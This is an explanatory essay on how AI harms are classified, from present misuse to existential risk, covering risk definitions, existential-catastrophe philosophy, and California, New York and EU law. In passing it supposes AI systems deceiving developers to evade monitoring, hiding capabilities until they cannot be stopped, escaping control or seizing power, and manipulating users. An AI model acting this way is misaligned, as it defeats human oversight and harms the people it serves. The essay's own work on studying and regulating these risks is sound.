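# Classifying AI harms, from present misuse to existential risk

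## What harm, hazard and risk mean, and why their classification is disputed

Classifying AI harms means sorting the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) does, or might do, into named categories. A scheme that sorts by a stated criterion is a taxonomy, and governments, companies, universities and campaigners have all published their own. The harms range from a wrongful arrest after a mistaken facial-recognition match to human extinction. People who worry about one end of that range often doubt that the other end deserves the attention it gets.

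### The 2023 statements

That doubt became a public argument in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

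In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that AI systems were already causing concentrated harm, and that a "rogue human" using AI would probably do the damage feared from a rogue machine sooner than a machine would. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported a second joint statement a few weeks later, from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Its signatories pointed to biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and urged policymakers to use the tools that researchers already had. The following year, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that extinction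 was an imagined threat and that the real ones included wrongful arrests, defamation and deepfake pornography.

The two sides overlapped. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed both statements, as did Alan Chan, who had helped collect signatures for the first. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan called the choice between the two concerns a false one because the problems share causes. Even the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks. Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate and partly empirical question.

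Two research communities are behind the two statements. AI safety grew out of the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more intelligent than people, and its members work mainly on dangerous capabilities and on keeping advanced systems under control. AI ethics draws on social science, critical theory and applied ethics, and its members study injustice and the harms of systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, gathered 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. The gap is real but perhaps narrower than this figure suggests, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and the same method classed about half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed.

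### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

Harm is damage or loss that someone or something has suffered. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. Risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity.

Microsoft's *Types of harm*, a checklist for product designers, includes a case that helps distinguish hazard, harm and risk. An automatic door fails to detect a wheelchair during an emergency evacuation, and there is no override button within reach. Such a door is a hazard from the day someone installs it, but it causes no harm until it traps someone. The risk depends on how likely a wheelchair user is to need the door in an emergency and how serious the consequences would be if it stayed shut.

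Governments wanted firmer wording, because they hoped to collect reports of such events across borders. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, supplied it in 2024, after what OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes as more than 18 months of deliberation. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

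- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard in almost the same words as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident and has not yet done so. Near misses therefore count as hazards. If the door jams and a passer-by forces it open in time, the event is a hazard, but it becomes an incident if the person inside is injured. The OECD also defines two categories more severe than the ordinary incident: the serious incident, which covers deaths and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and the AI disaster, which may exceed a society's capacity to cope.

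For risk, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, gives a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = probability × severity

If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a thousand people equals the certain injury of one. NIST does not require this multiplication, and it warns that failing to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. The warning matters most for events that have never happened, because there is no record from which to estimate their probability.

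Philosophers have found harm difficult to define. On a common account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. Lead in food is hard to fit into this account. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) note that small amounts can slowly damage people's mental health, although no one could perceive the lead in a single meal. If we compare one meal with and without lead, nobody is noticeably worse off, but if we compare years of meals, many people are. The OECD's phrase "series of events" can cover such cases, and Perset and Aranda say explicitly that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

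### Does it matter if a list mixes risks with harms?

Many published taxonomies do not follow these distinctions. Pownall and Kanayama (2025) argue in *Risks vs. Harms* that industry and academia regularly misunderstand the terms "risk" and "harm". One of their examples is the Microsoft checklist, which lists "inadequate fail-safes" in a column headed "Harm". A missing fail-safe is a hazard, because it hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. They also say that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review prepared for the 2025 Paris AI summit, cited a taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. That taxonomy came from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies that Pownall founded.

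They expect this confusion to lead to misguided legislation and to companies neglecting actual harms. They also suspect that companies talk about risk because it can present damage already done as speculation.

The distinction between actual and potential harm is hard to maintain, even for people who care about it. Pownall and Kanayama describe risks as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out likelihood, a part of every standard definition. AIAAIC's definition of an incident includes events that only potentially cause harm. Perset and Aranda separate actual from potential harm, but state in an annex that they use "harm" as an umbrella term for both.

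Mixing hazards with harms probably changes few decisions for a designer using the Microsoft list, which is meant to prompt ideas during development. A designer who reads about the door will add an override button whatever the column is called. *List of Harms*, an adaptation of that checklist, separates the two, with "inadequate testing" as the hazard and "injury" as the harm. This helps readers see that one repair might prevent several kinds of harm. For example, "social bias" is listed as the hazard behind five different harms, including unfair allocation of opportunities and stereotyping.

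Incident counts depend on how an incident is defined. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event". It would therefore count the jammed door with the lucky passer-by, which is not an incident under the OECD definition. Readers need to know which definition a total uses before comparing it with another or taking a rise as proof of increasing damage.

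In law, the distinction can determine whether a company has to report an event. Suppose an advanced model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the developer catches it before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires the developer to report this within 15 days. The EU AI Act requires a report only for a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues read as resting primarily on harm that has already happened, so the same event would probably not trigger it. When the EU duty applies, the deadline depends on the kind of harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 otherwise. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion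 dollars in damage, but the final text adopts California's definition.

The legislators who wrote these laws did not confuse risk with harm, though. They drew the line between the two in different places, presumably on purpose. The comparison supports the claim that the line matters, but not the stronger claim that careless taxonomies do damage. Pownall and Kanayama give no example of a statute that went wrong, or a victim whom a company ignored, because someone misclassified a term.

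The choice between "harm" and "risk" matters to the 2023 dispute over priorities. Human extinction can appear on a list of risks but not on a list of harms already suffered, and it will always come first if possible harms are ranked by severity alone. Much of the disagreement is already present in the choice of which list to make.

### What a taxonomy is for, and what makes one good

People build taxonomies of AI harm to count incidents, see whether any kind is becoming more common, determine who is responsible, choose a remedy, and decide what to deal with first. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) adds public education as a purpose. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for reporting incidents, partly to help policymakers identify high-risk systems.

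A good taxonomy has categories that do not overlap, because an event that fits two of them gets counted twice or assigned to one arbitrarily. Overlap is hard to avoid. Under the OECD definition, a copyright violation may count as both a breach of rights and harm to property, and damage to an election counts as harm to infrastructure in some countries and to communities in others. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, tried to make their 66 types of harm mutually exclusive. Fraud still appears twice, as an economic and corporate harm and as a financial harm to individuals, although many frauds hurt both a bank and its customer.

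The categories should also cover every case. One way to guarantee this is to sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, as safety engineers do when they trace the possible causes of a failure. Each question has only two possible answers, so every case ends up in a category. Critch and Russell built their taxonomy this way, but they warn that completeness does little to show that a taxonomy is useful. For example, sorting AI harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case without overlap, but the categories would be useless. Adding an "other" category also makes any list complete, but the list becomes less informative as the technology changes and more cases fall under "other". Sidhu and colleagues observe that this would now happen to most incidents in a taxonomy based on the methods used before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language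 models.

Different people should also put the same case in the same category. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed a harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database partly to reduce disagreement among the people who label incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced this disagreement but could not eliminate it. The database now hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to all the incidents in the database.

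Having several classifications may still be sensible. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large review from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that some existing schemes describe how a risk arises and others describe the kind of hazard or harm. Neither sort of category fitted into the other, so the MIT team built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for domains. The separation is still incomplete. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) objects that one of the domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can also be read as a cause.

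The "identity theft" row of the Microsoft checklist shows why one scheme rarely serves every purpose. It covers two situations. In one, a fraudster uses synthetic speech to imitate a customer's voice and get into a bank account. In the other, the bank's system mistakes someone else for the account holder, without any deception. A bank adding up its customers' losses is right to count both together, because the customer loses money either way. But the row is close to useless for choosing a remedy. The fraud calls for the police and a check that a cloned voice cannot pass, while the system's mistake involves no criminal and calls for a more accurate recogniser or none at all.

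## What counts as existential or catastrophic

The signatories of the 2023 statement warned of extinction. Much of the philosophy behind their concern deals with existential risk, a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Legislators use the terms "catastrophic" and "systemic" instead, and under California law an event that seriously injures more than 50 people can count as catastrophic.

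### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in a 2002 paper. His main definition, quoted in Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), covers any risk whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom changed the second half to the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". With the word "desirable", the definition explicitly depends on someone's judgment about which developments are worth having.

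Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its biology. He would not call it a catastrophe in itself if our descendants changed so much that they no longer belonged to our species.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord thinks of potential as the set of futures still open to us, including those that depend on technology nobody has invented yet. People may survive an existential catastrophe, but nearly all the good futures would no longer be possible.

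To show how existential risks relate to ordinary ones, Bostrom draws a grid. One axis is scope, the size of the population at risk. The other is severity, which has three main levels: "imperceptible" harm is barely noticeable, "endurable" harm is significant but does not ruin people's lives, and "crushing" harm means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Probability also affects how serious a risk is, but he leaves it off the diagram. These are his examples for the three narrowest levels of scope:

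| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | One extra vehicle in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Global warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |

Trans-generational risks are broader in scope than these and affect people for many generations. Pan-generational risks affect all or almost all future generations. A risk is existential if it is pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. The short-lived tyranny would ruin lives in every country, but it is not an existential catastrophe because it ends too soon to be pan-generational.

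The chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in *Calamity Theory*, a book on existential-risk thinking, criticizes how Bostrom's system classifies genocide. It objects that genocide is by definition not an existential risk in that system, since it supposedly affects one kind of human life and leaves the whole intact. Bostrom does not suggest that genocide is tolerable, and he puts it in the column for crushing harm. But he says that, for any fixed probability, risks become more serious towards the top right of the grid, so he ranks a genocide below an existential catastrophe. A reader who rejects that ranking probably disagrees with him about how much future generations matter, and redrawing the grid would not settle that disagreement.

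### Four outcomes

Suppose that someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen and then releases it. The pandemic could end in at least four ways:

- Everyone dies. This is extinction.
- A few million people survive, but neither they nor their descendants ever rebuild an industrial society. This is unrecoverable collapse.
- Governments impose emergency rule, and one of them uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, anywhere and for good. This is permanent dystopia.
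- A billion people die, and the survivors rebuild within a century. This is a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

Extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia are the three kinds of existential catastrophe that Ord distinguishes. A pandemic from which humanity recovers would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, even if it were the deadliest event in history. Risks of astronomical suffering, meaning suffering on a far greater scale than any so far, mostly belong with permanent dystopia. They would also fit in a further column of Bostrom's diagram, marked "hellish".

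Bostrom divides these outcomes differently, because he defines his classes by technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the maximum feasible control over nature. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it, which he calls permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way, which he calls flawed realisation, or reach it in good order and ruin its prospects later. An unrecoverable collapse counts as stagnation. A permanent worldwide regime counts as stagnation if it blocks new technology, and as flawed realisation if it has mature technology.

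In one of Bostrom's examples, machine intelligence without conscious experience replaces biological intelligence, leaving a wealthy future that nobody experiences. Most people would call this human extinction, but Bostrom classifies it as flawed realisation because intelligence from Earth carries on. Two authors could therefore agree about what would happen in such a scenario and still report different figures for the risk of extinction.

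Permanence is also difficult to establish, because nobody living through a collapse could know that it would last for ever. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define the term by how history turns out (ex post) or by how an event changes humanity's prospects at the time (ex ante). If the survivors of the pandemic had a 1% chance of rebuilding and succeeded, the pandemic would be an existential catastrophe under the ex ante definition but not under the ex post one.

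Greaves also asks whether an ex ante definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. If a war left every good future possible but made all of them much less likely, humanity's potential in the strict sense would be intact, but the expected value of its future would have fallen sharply. This difference could matter a good deal for AI, since a bad transition to advanced systems might make good futures less likely without ruling any out.

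### Whose idea of potential?

The main objection to these definitions is that "potential" brings in contested values. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make this objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021), arguing that the most influential work on existential risk takes a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three views: that humanity should use technology to transform itself, that more happy lives always make the world better, and that the far future matters more than almost anything else. Few people hold all three, so Cremer and Kemp consider the field's morality unrepresentative. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which futures would be good.

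Bostrom's account of existential catastrophe includes outcomes that some people would welcome. Suppose that people achieve peace, good health and a stable climate, then decide that they have enough technology and never change their minds. This is permanent stagnation of the kind Bostrom calls plateauing, and he describes the stagnation class as comparable in seriousness to extinction. Many people would think that this society had succeeded. He also writes that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, though some people would be glad if nobody ever re-engineered human beings.

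Bostrom admits that the concept is partly evaluative, and his paper answers the objection eight years before Cremer and Kemp published it. He argues that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so we should preserve and improve our ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. That means preventing any event that would take the choice away. A religious traditionalist and an enthusiast for space travel want different futures, but human extinction would rule out both.

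He adds that people can reach a similar conclusion from different starting points. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who treats the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. A few cases are uncontroversial. For example, hardly anyone would dispute that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused, had wasted its prospects.

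This reply works well for extinction, unrecoverable collapse and a regime that nobody can remove, because all three take choices away from people whatever their values. It works much less well for plateauing. A society that has chosen to stop developing technology, and could start again at any time, has kept its options open, yet under Bostrom's criterion it suffers an existential catastrophe if it never restarts. His list of what humanity should acquire before settling its aims also includes "far greater technological capabilities", which is part of what the critics dispute. Cremer and Kemp seem to be right about this part of his scheme. Ord's wording is less open to this objection because it sets no technological target, but somebody still has to judge which of the lost futures were good.

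### Should "existential" just mean extinction?

One way to avoid the dispute is to define existential risk more narrowly. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that, in debates about AI, the term should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Ord use it more broadly, but say people arguing about AI mostly have extinction in mind.

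They make the proposal because they found the vocabulary in disorder. Authors describe the risks of advanced AI as "extreme", "large-scale", "catastrophic" or "existential", and readers often cannot tell whether these are different categories. Swoboda and colleagues give examples from both camps:

- Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves in her book *Unmasking AI* between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them.
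- Aidan Gomez, another critic and the head of the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as if they were the same thing.
- Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article.
- A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses both "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying how they differ.

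These texts are hand-picked, and Swoboda and colleagues did not count how often the terms get mixed up, but the examples do show that people in both camps confuse them. The confusion matters because if human extinction and an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people are both called "catastrophic AI risk", a critic who argues only that machines will not wipe out humanity may seem to have dismissed both.

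Restricting the term to extinction would make it clearer, because whether any humans are alive is a factual question that people can answer without a theory of what makes a future desirable. Cremer and Kemp's objection would then be much weaker.

Restricting the term to extinction would also exclude several of the outcomes that people who work on AI fear most. It would not cover an AI system seizing control of the world and keeping a million people in captivity for ever, an unrecoverable collapse, or a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent, because none of these requires extinction. It would also leave out a future of endless, intense suffering, although many people would think that worse than extinction. Accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms gradually wear a society down, would mostly be excluded too, since such a decline need not kill everyone.

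Narrowing "existential risk" to mean only extinction looks unnecessary. "Extinction risk" already names that idea, and the 2023 statement used "extinction" in that sense. If "existential" came to mean the same thing, there would be no short name for permanent collapse and dystopia. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by writing "extinction" when they mean it.

### What the law calls catastrophic

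Legislators need a definition that a company can apply before anything has gone wrong and that a court can check afterwards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" in this way. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the act, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to one of two results:

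- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The damage must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity of the federal government.

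These conditions exclude some harms that kill many people. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand suicides over several years, each would be a separate event, so the total would not count toward the threshold. Suppose instead that a hospital relied on a model to calculate doses, and an error in one batch killed 60 patients. The deaths would exceed the threshold, but the mistake is probably not murder or assault, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The incident would therefore probably fall outside "catastrophic risk" under SB 53.

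The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion and covers the same three kinds of conduct. It also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*.

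The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a casualty figure, as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products and companies that build on a model.

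A definition this broad needs some filling in. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Bengio and other independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act, specifies four systemic risks in the EU sense:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to build;
- loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
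- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies that follow the Code must always assess these four risks, as CSET explains, and must also look for others. The Code's examples of others include risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. An AI model that spread racial bias through thousands of recruitment tools might therefore pose a systemic risk in the EU sense even if nobody died.

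The Code also lists characteristics that help to identify a systemic risk. One is that the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse, but this is not a requirement. Bostrom and Ord, by contrast, never count damage that humanity can repair as existential.

The EU rules apply now. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but it did not delay the duties on systemic risk as the EU defines it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

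### Fifty deaths and eight billion

The California and New York definitions have no upper limit, so "catastrophic risk" includes everything from an attack that injures 51 people to the end of the species. Dividing the world's population by the threshold gives the size of that range:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = 160,000,000 ≈ 10^8.2

On Bostrom's grid, an attack that kills 50 people in one city is a local harm, well short of a global catastrophe. Extinction would kill as many people as 160 million such attacks.

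| Event | Lives lost | Multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident at the California and New York threshold | 50 | 1 |
| Pandemic that kills 1% of humanity | 80 million | 1.6 million |
| War that kills 99% of humanity | 7.92 billion | 158 million |
| Extinction, counting people now alive | 8 billion | 160 million |
| Extinction, counting future lives as well | at least 10^16 | at least 2 × 10^14 |

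The last figure comes from Bostrom. He assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of roughly a hundred years each. On this count, the gap between the legal threshold and extinction grows from eight orders of magnitude to more than 14. Philosophers dispute whether lives that never begin should count as losses.

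Future lives also explain why Bostrom and Ord draw their line at permanence. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, thought the difference between extinction and a war that kills 99% of humanity was much greater than the difference between that war and peace. Extinction would kill only 80 million more people than the war, but the war's survivors could rebuild, and all of later history would depend on them. Anyone who counts only the people now alive will see little reason to put extinction in a separate category.

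### Why a legislator might choose the low number

There are good reasons to set the threshold at 50 deaths, even though that number can seem too small for the scale of the problem. Investigators know events of that size from industrial accidents and terrorist attacks. No authority could enforce a duty to report an extinction, and a company could easily argue that an unprecedented event was not "foreseeable and material".

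A low threshold also produces information sooner. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people unprotected if they wait. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by generating evidence about AI risks for later laws. Companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the threshold were a million deaths, companies could leave out most of the informative cases.

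A low threshold is easier to defend because these duties are mild. When a law mainly requires companies to publish and report, covering too many risks just gives them some extra paperwork. Covering too many would matter more if the law banned deployment. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the earlier version of the RAISE Act, with its threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final law has a lower threshold and no such prohibition.

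That fits the explanation but does not prove it, since New York was also copying California. California's own threshold fell during drafting, from more than 100 people in one State Assembly analysis of the bill to more than 50 in the Assembly's September 2025 analysis. The findings at the start of the act state the purpose of the reports but do not explain the figure.

A low threshold helps more if small disasters give warning of large ones. They plausibly do for biological weapons. A model that helped someone make a pathogen that killed 60 people would have shown much of the ability needed for something far worse, and officials would have reason to act. Loss of control may come with less warning, because a system that hid its abilities until nobody could stop it would not cause a series of 50-death incidents first. SB 53 partly accounts for this by requiring reports of deceptive models.

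## Sorting AI harms by cause

A terrorist who makes a pathogen with a model's help and a hospital whose model miscalculates doses could each kill 60 people, but the two harms need different remedies. Many taxonomies therefore sort AI harms by cause rather than size.

### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. An accident, or malfunction, meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

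Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out a good deal because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. Their main example is the role of railways in the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railways ran on interlocking schedules, so governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example shows how a technology could contribute to a disaster even when nobody misuses it and it works as intended.

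Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, meaning harm from how AI changes incentives, markets or institutions. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. If AI helped a rival track the state's missiles and submarines, the state might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

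Misuse, accidents and structural risks differ in whose behaviour would have to change to prevent them. To prevent misuse, we can limit a malicious person's access to AI or change their motives, and to prevent accidents, we can make engineers more careful or more competent. Changing one person's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk, because anyone else in the same position would face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The remedies for structural risks are mostly collective, such as regulation, liability rules and treaties.

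Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

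The Uber crash seems to be both an accident and a structural harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can accept this overlap because they describe structure as a perspective that complements accident and misuse. But if an incident database allows only one cause per event, whoever labels the crash has to leave out either the engineers' decision or the pressure behind it.

This idea can be stretched too far, since almost every harm has some incentive behind it. One test, drawn from the avalanche comparison, is whether the harm would have been about as likely with different people in charge. The answer may be yes for the railways of 1914, but it is harder to say for Uber, because a more stubborn engineer might have left the automatic emergency braking on.

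### What counts as misuse

Misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to achieve a harmful outcome. The wording goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of security threats by Brundage, Avin, Dafoe and 23 others. They considered only cases in which an individual or organisation sets out to undermine someone else's security. They excluded both mass unemployment and competition that leads companies to neglect safety, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". A year later, Dafoe and Zwetsloot described much of what the survey excluded as structural.

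Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, adopt the same definition and state that it excludes accidents and incompetent use. A doctor who carelessly trusts a chatbot's wrong answer about a dose has not misused it in this sense. Usage has not always been this strict, and Brundage and colleagues themselves mention algorithmic bias as an "unintentional" form of misuse.

The definition of misuse depends on intent and on a judgment about which outcomes are harmful. Anderljung and Hazell concede that this judgment is value-laden and that misuse is "an undeniably contentious and political concept". One of their examples of misuse is the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghurs. They cite a United Nations report that the persecution may amount to crimes against humanity, but the officials who run the system presumably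 consider it public security.

Brundage and colleagues judge harm from the victim's point of view, but by that standard a burglar whom the police identify by facial recognition is also harmed, and few people would call that misuse. Anderljung and Hazell deal with this problem by keeping to cases that large parts of society would see as harmful. That is sensible for a policy paper, but it gives little help with disputed cases, where people most need a definition.

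### From a scam to a pandemic

Misuse is a cause of harm, while existential risk is defined by how bad and how lasting the outcome would be, so a single event can be both. Public debate often treats them as competing concerns, as though people had to choose which to worry about.

Sorting AI harms by cause puts all deliberate misuse in one category, whether it harms one company or could threaten everyone. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, describe a finance worker who transferred $25 million to scammers after they used AI to impersonate several of his colleagues on a video call. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recall the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with poison gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and hoped to bring about the end of the world. They fear that AI could help a group with the same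 aim create and spread a pathogen far deadlier than natural ones.

The size of a harm still affects the remedy. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone obtains the necessary capabilities and uses them, the use causes harm, and society responds. Filtering messages and prosecuting the senders may be enough to deal with phishing emails. Prosecution would come much too late after the release of a pandemic pathogen, so there is a stronger case for acting at the start of the chain, by limiting what a model can do or who may use it.

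Limits meant to prevent misuse also block people with good reasons to use the model. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", and they support restricting capabilities when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted intervention is possible. Restrictions can also apply to things other than AI. A design for a new toxin is dangerous only if someone can make and distribute the toxin, so controls on chemical ingredients can work even when the design is already available.

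### Who is accountable?

In the taxonomy that Critch and Russell built from yes-or-no questions, the criterion is accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. It covers only harm on the scale of a whole society. The questions produce six types, which they illustrate mostly with invented stories:

| Type | How it differs from the others | Example |
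|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is primarily accountable for the technology | Trading algorithms from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society | An advice chatbot spreads so widely that whole groups of friends quit their jobs |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major effect, but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust one another |
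| 4. Willful indifference | The creators foresaw harm but did not aim at it | A company profits from software that leads its users to create problems for each other |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | The creators intend harm and do not act for a state | Criminals make delivery drones carry explosives |
| 6. State weaponization | The creators intend harm and act for a state | An army uses drones for mass killing |

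The stock market example is a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped more than a trillion dollars off US share prices within minutes. People then reversed the damage.

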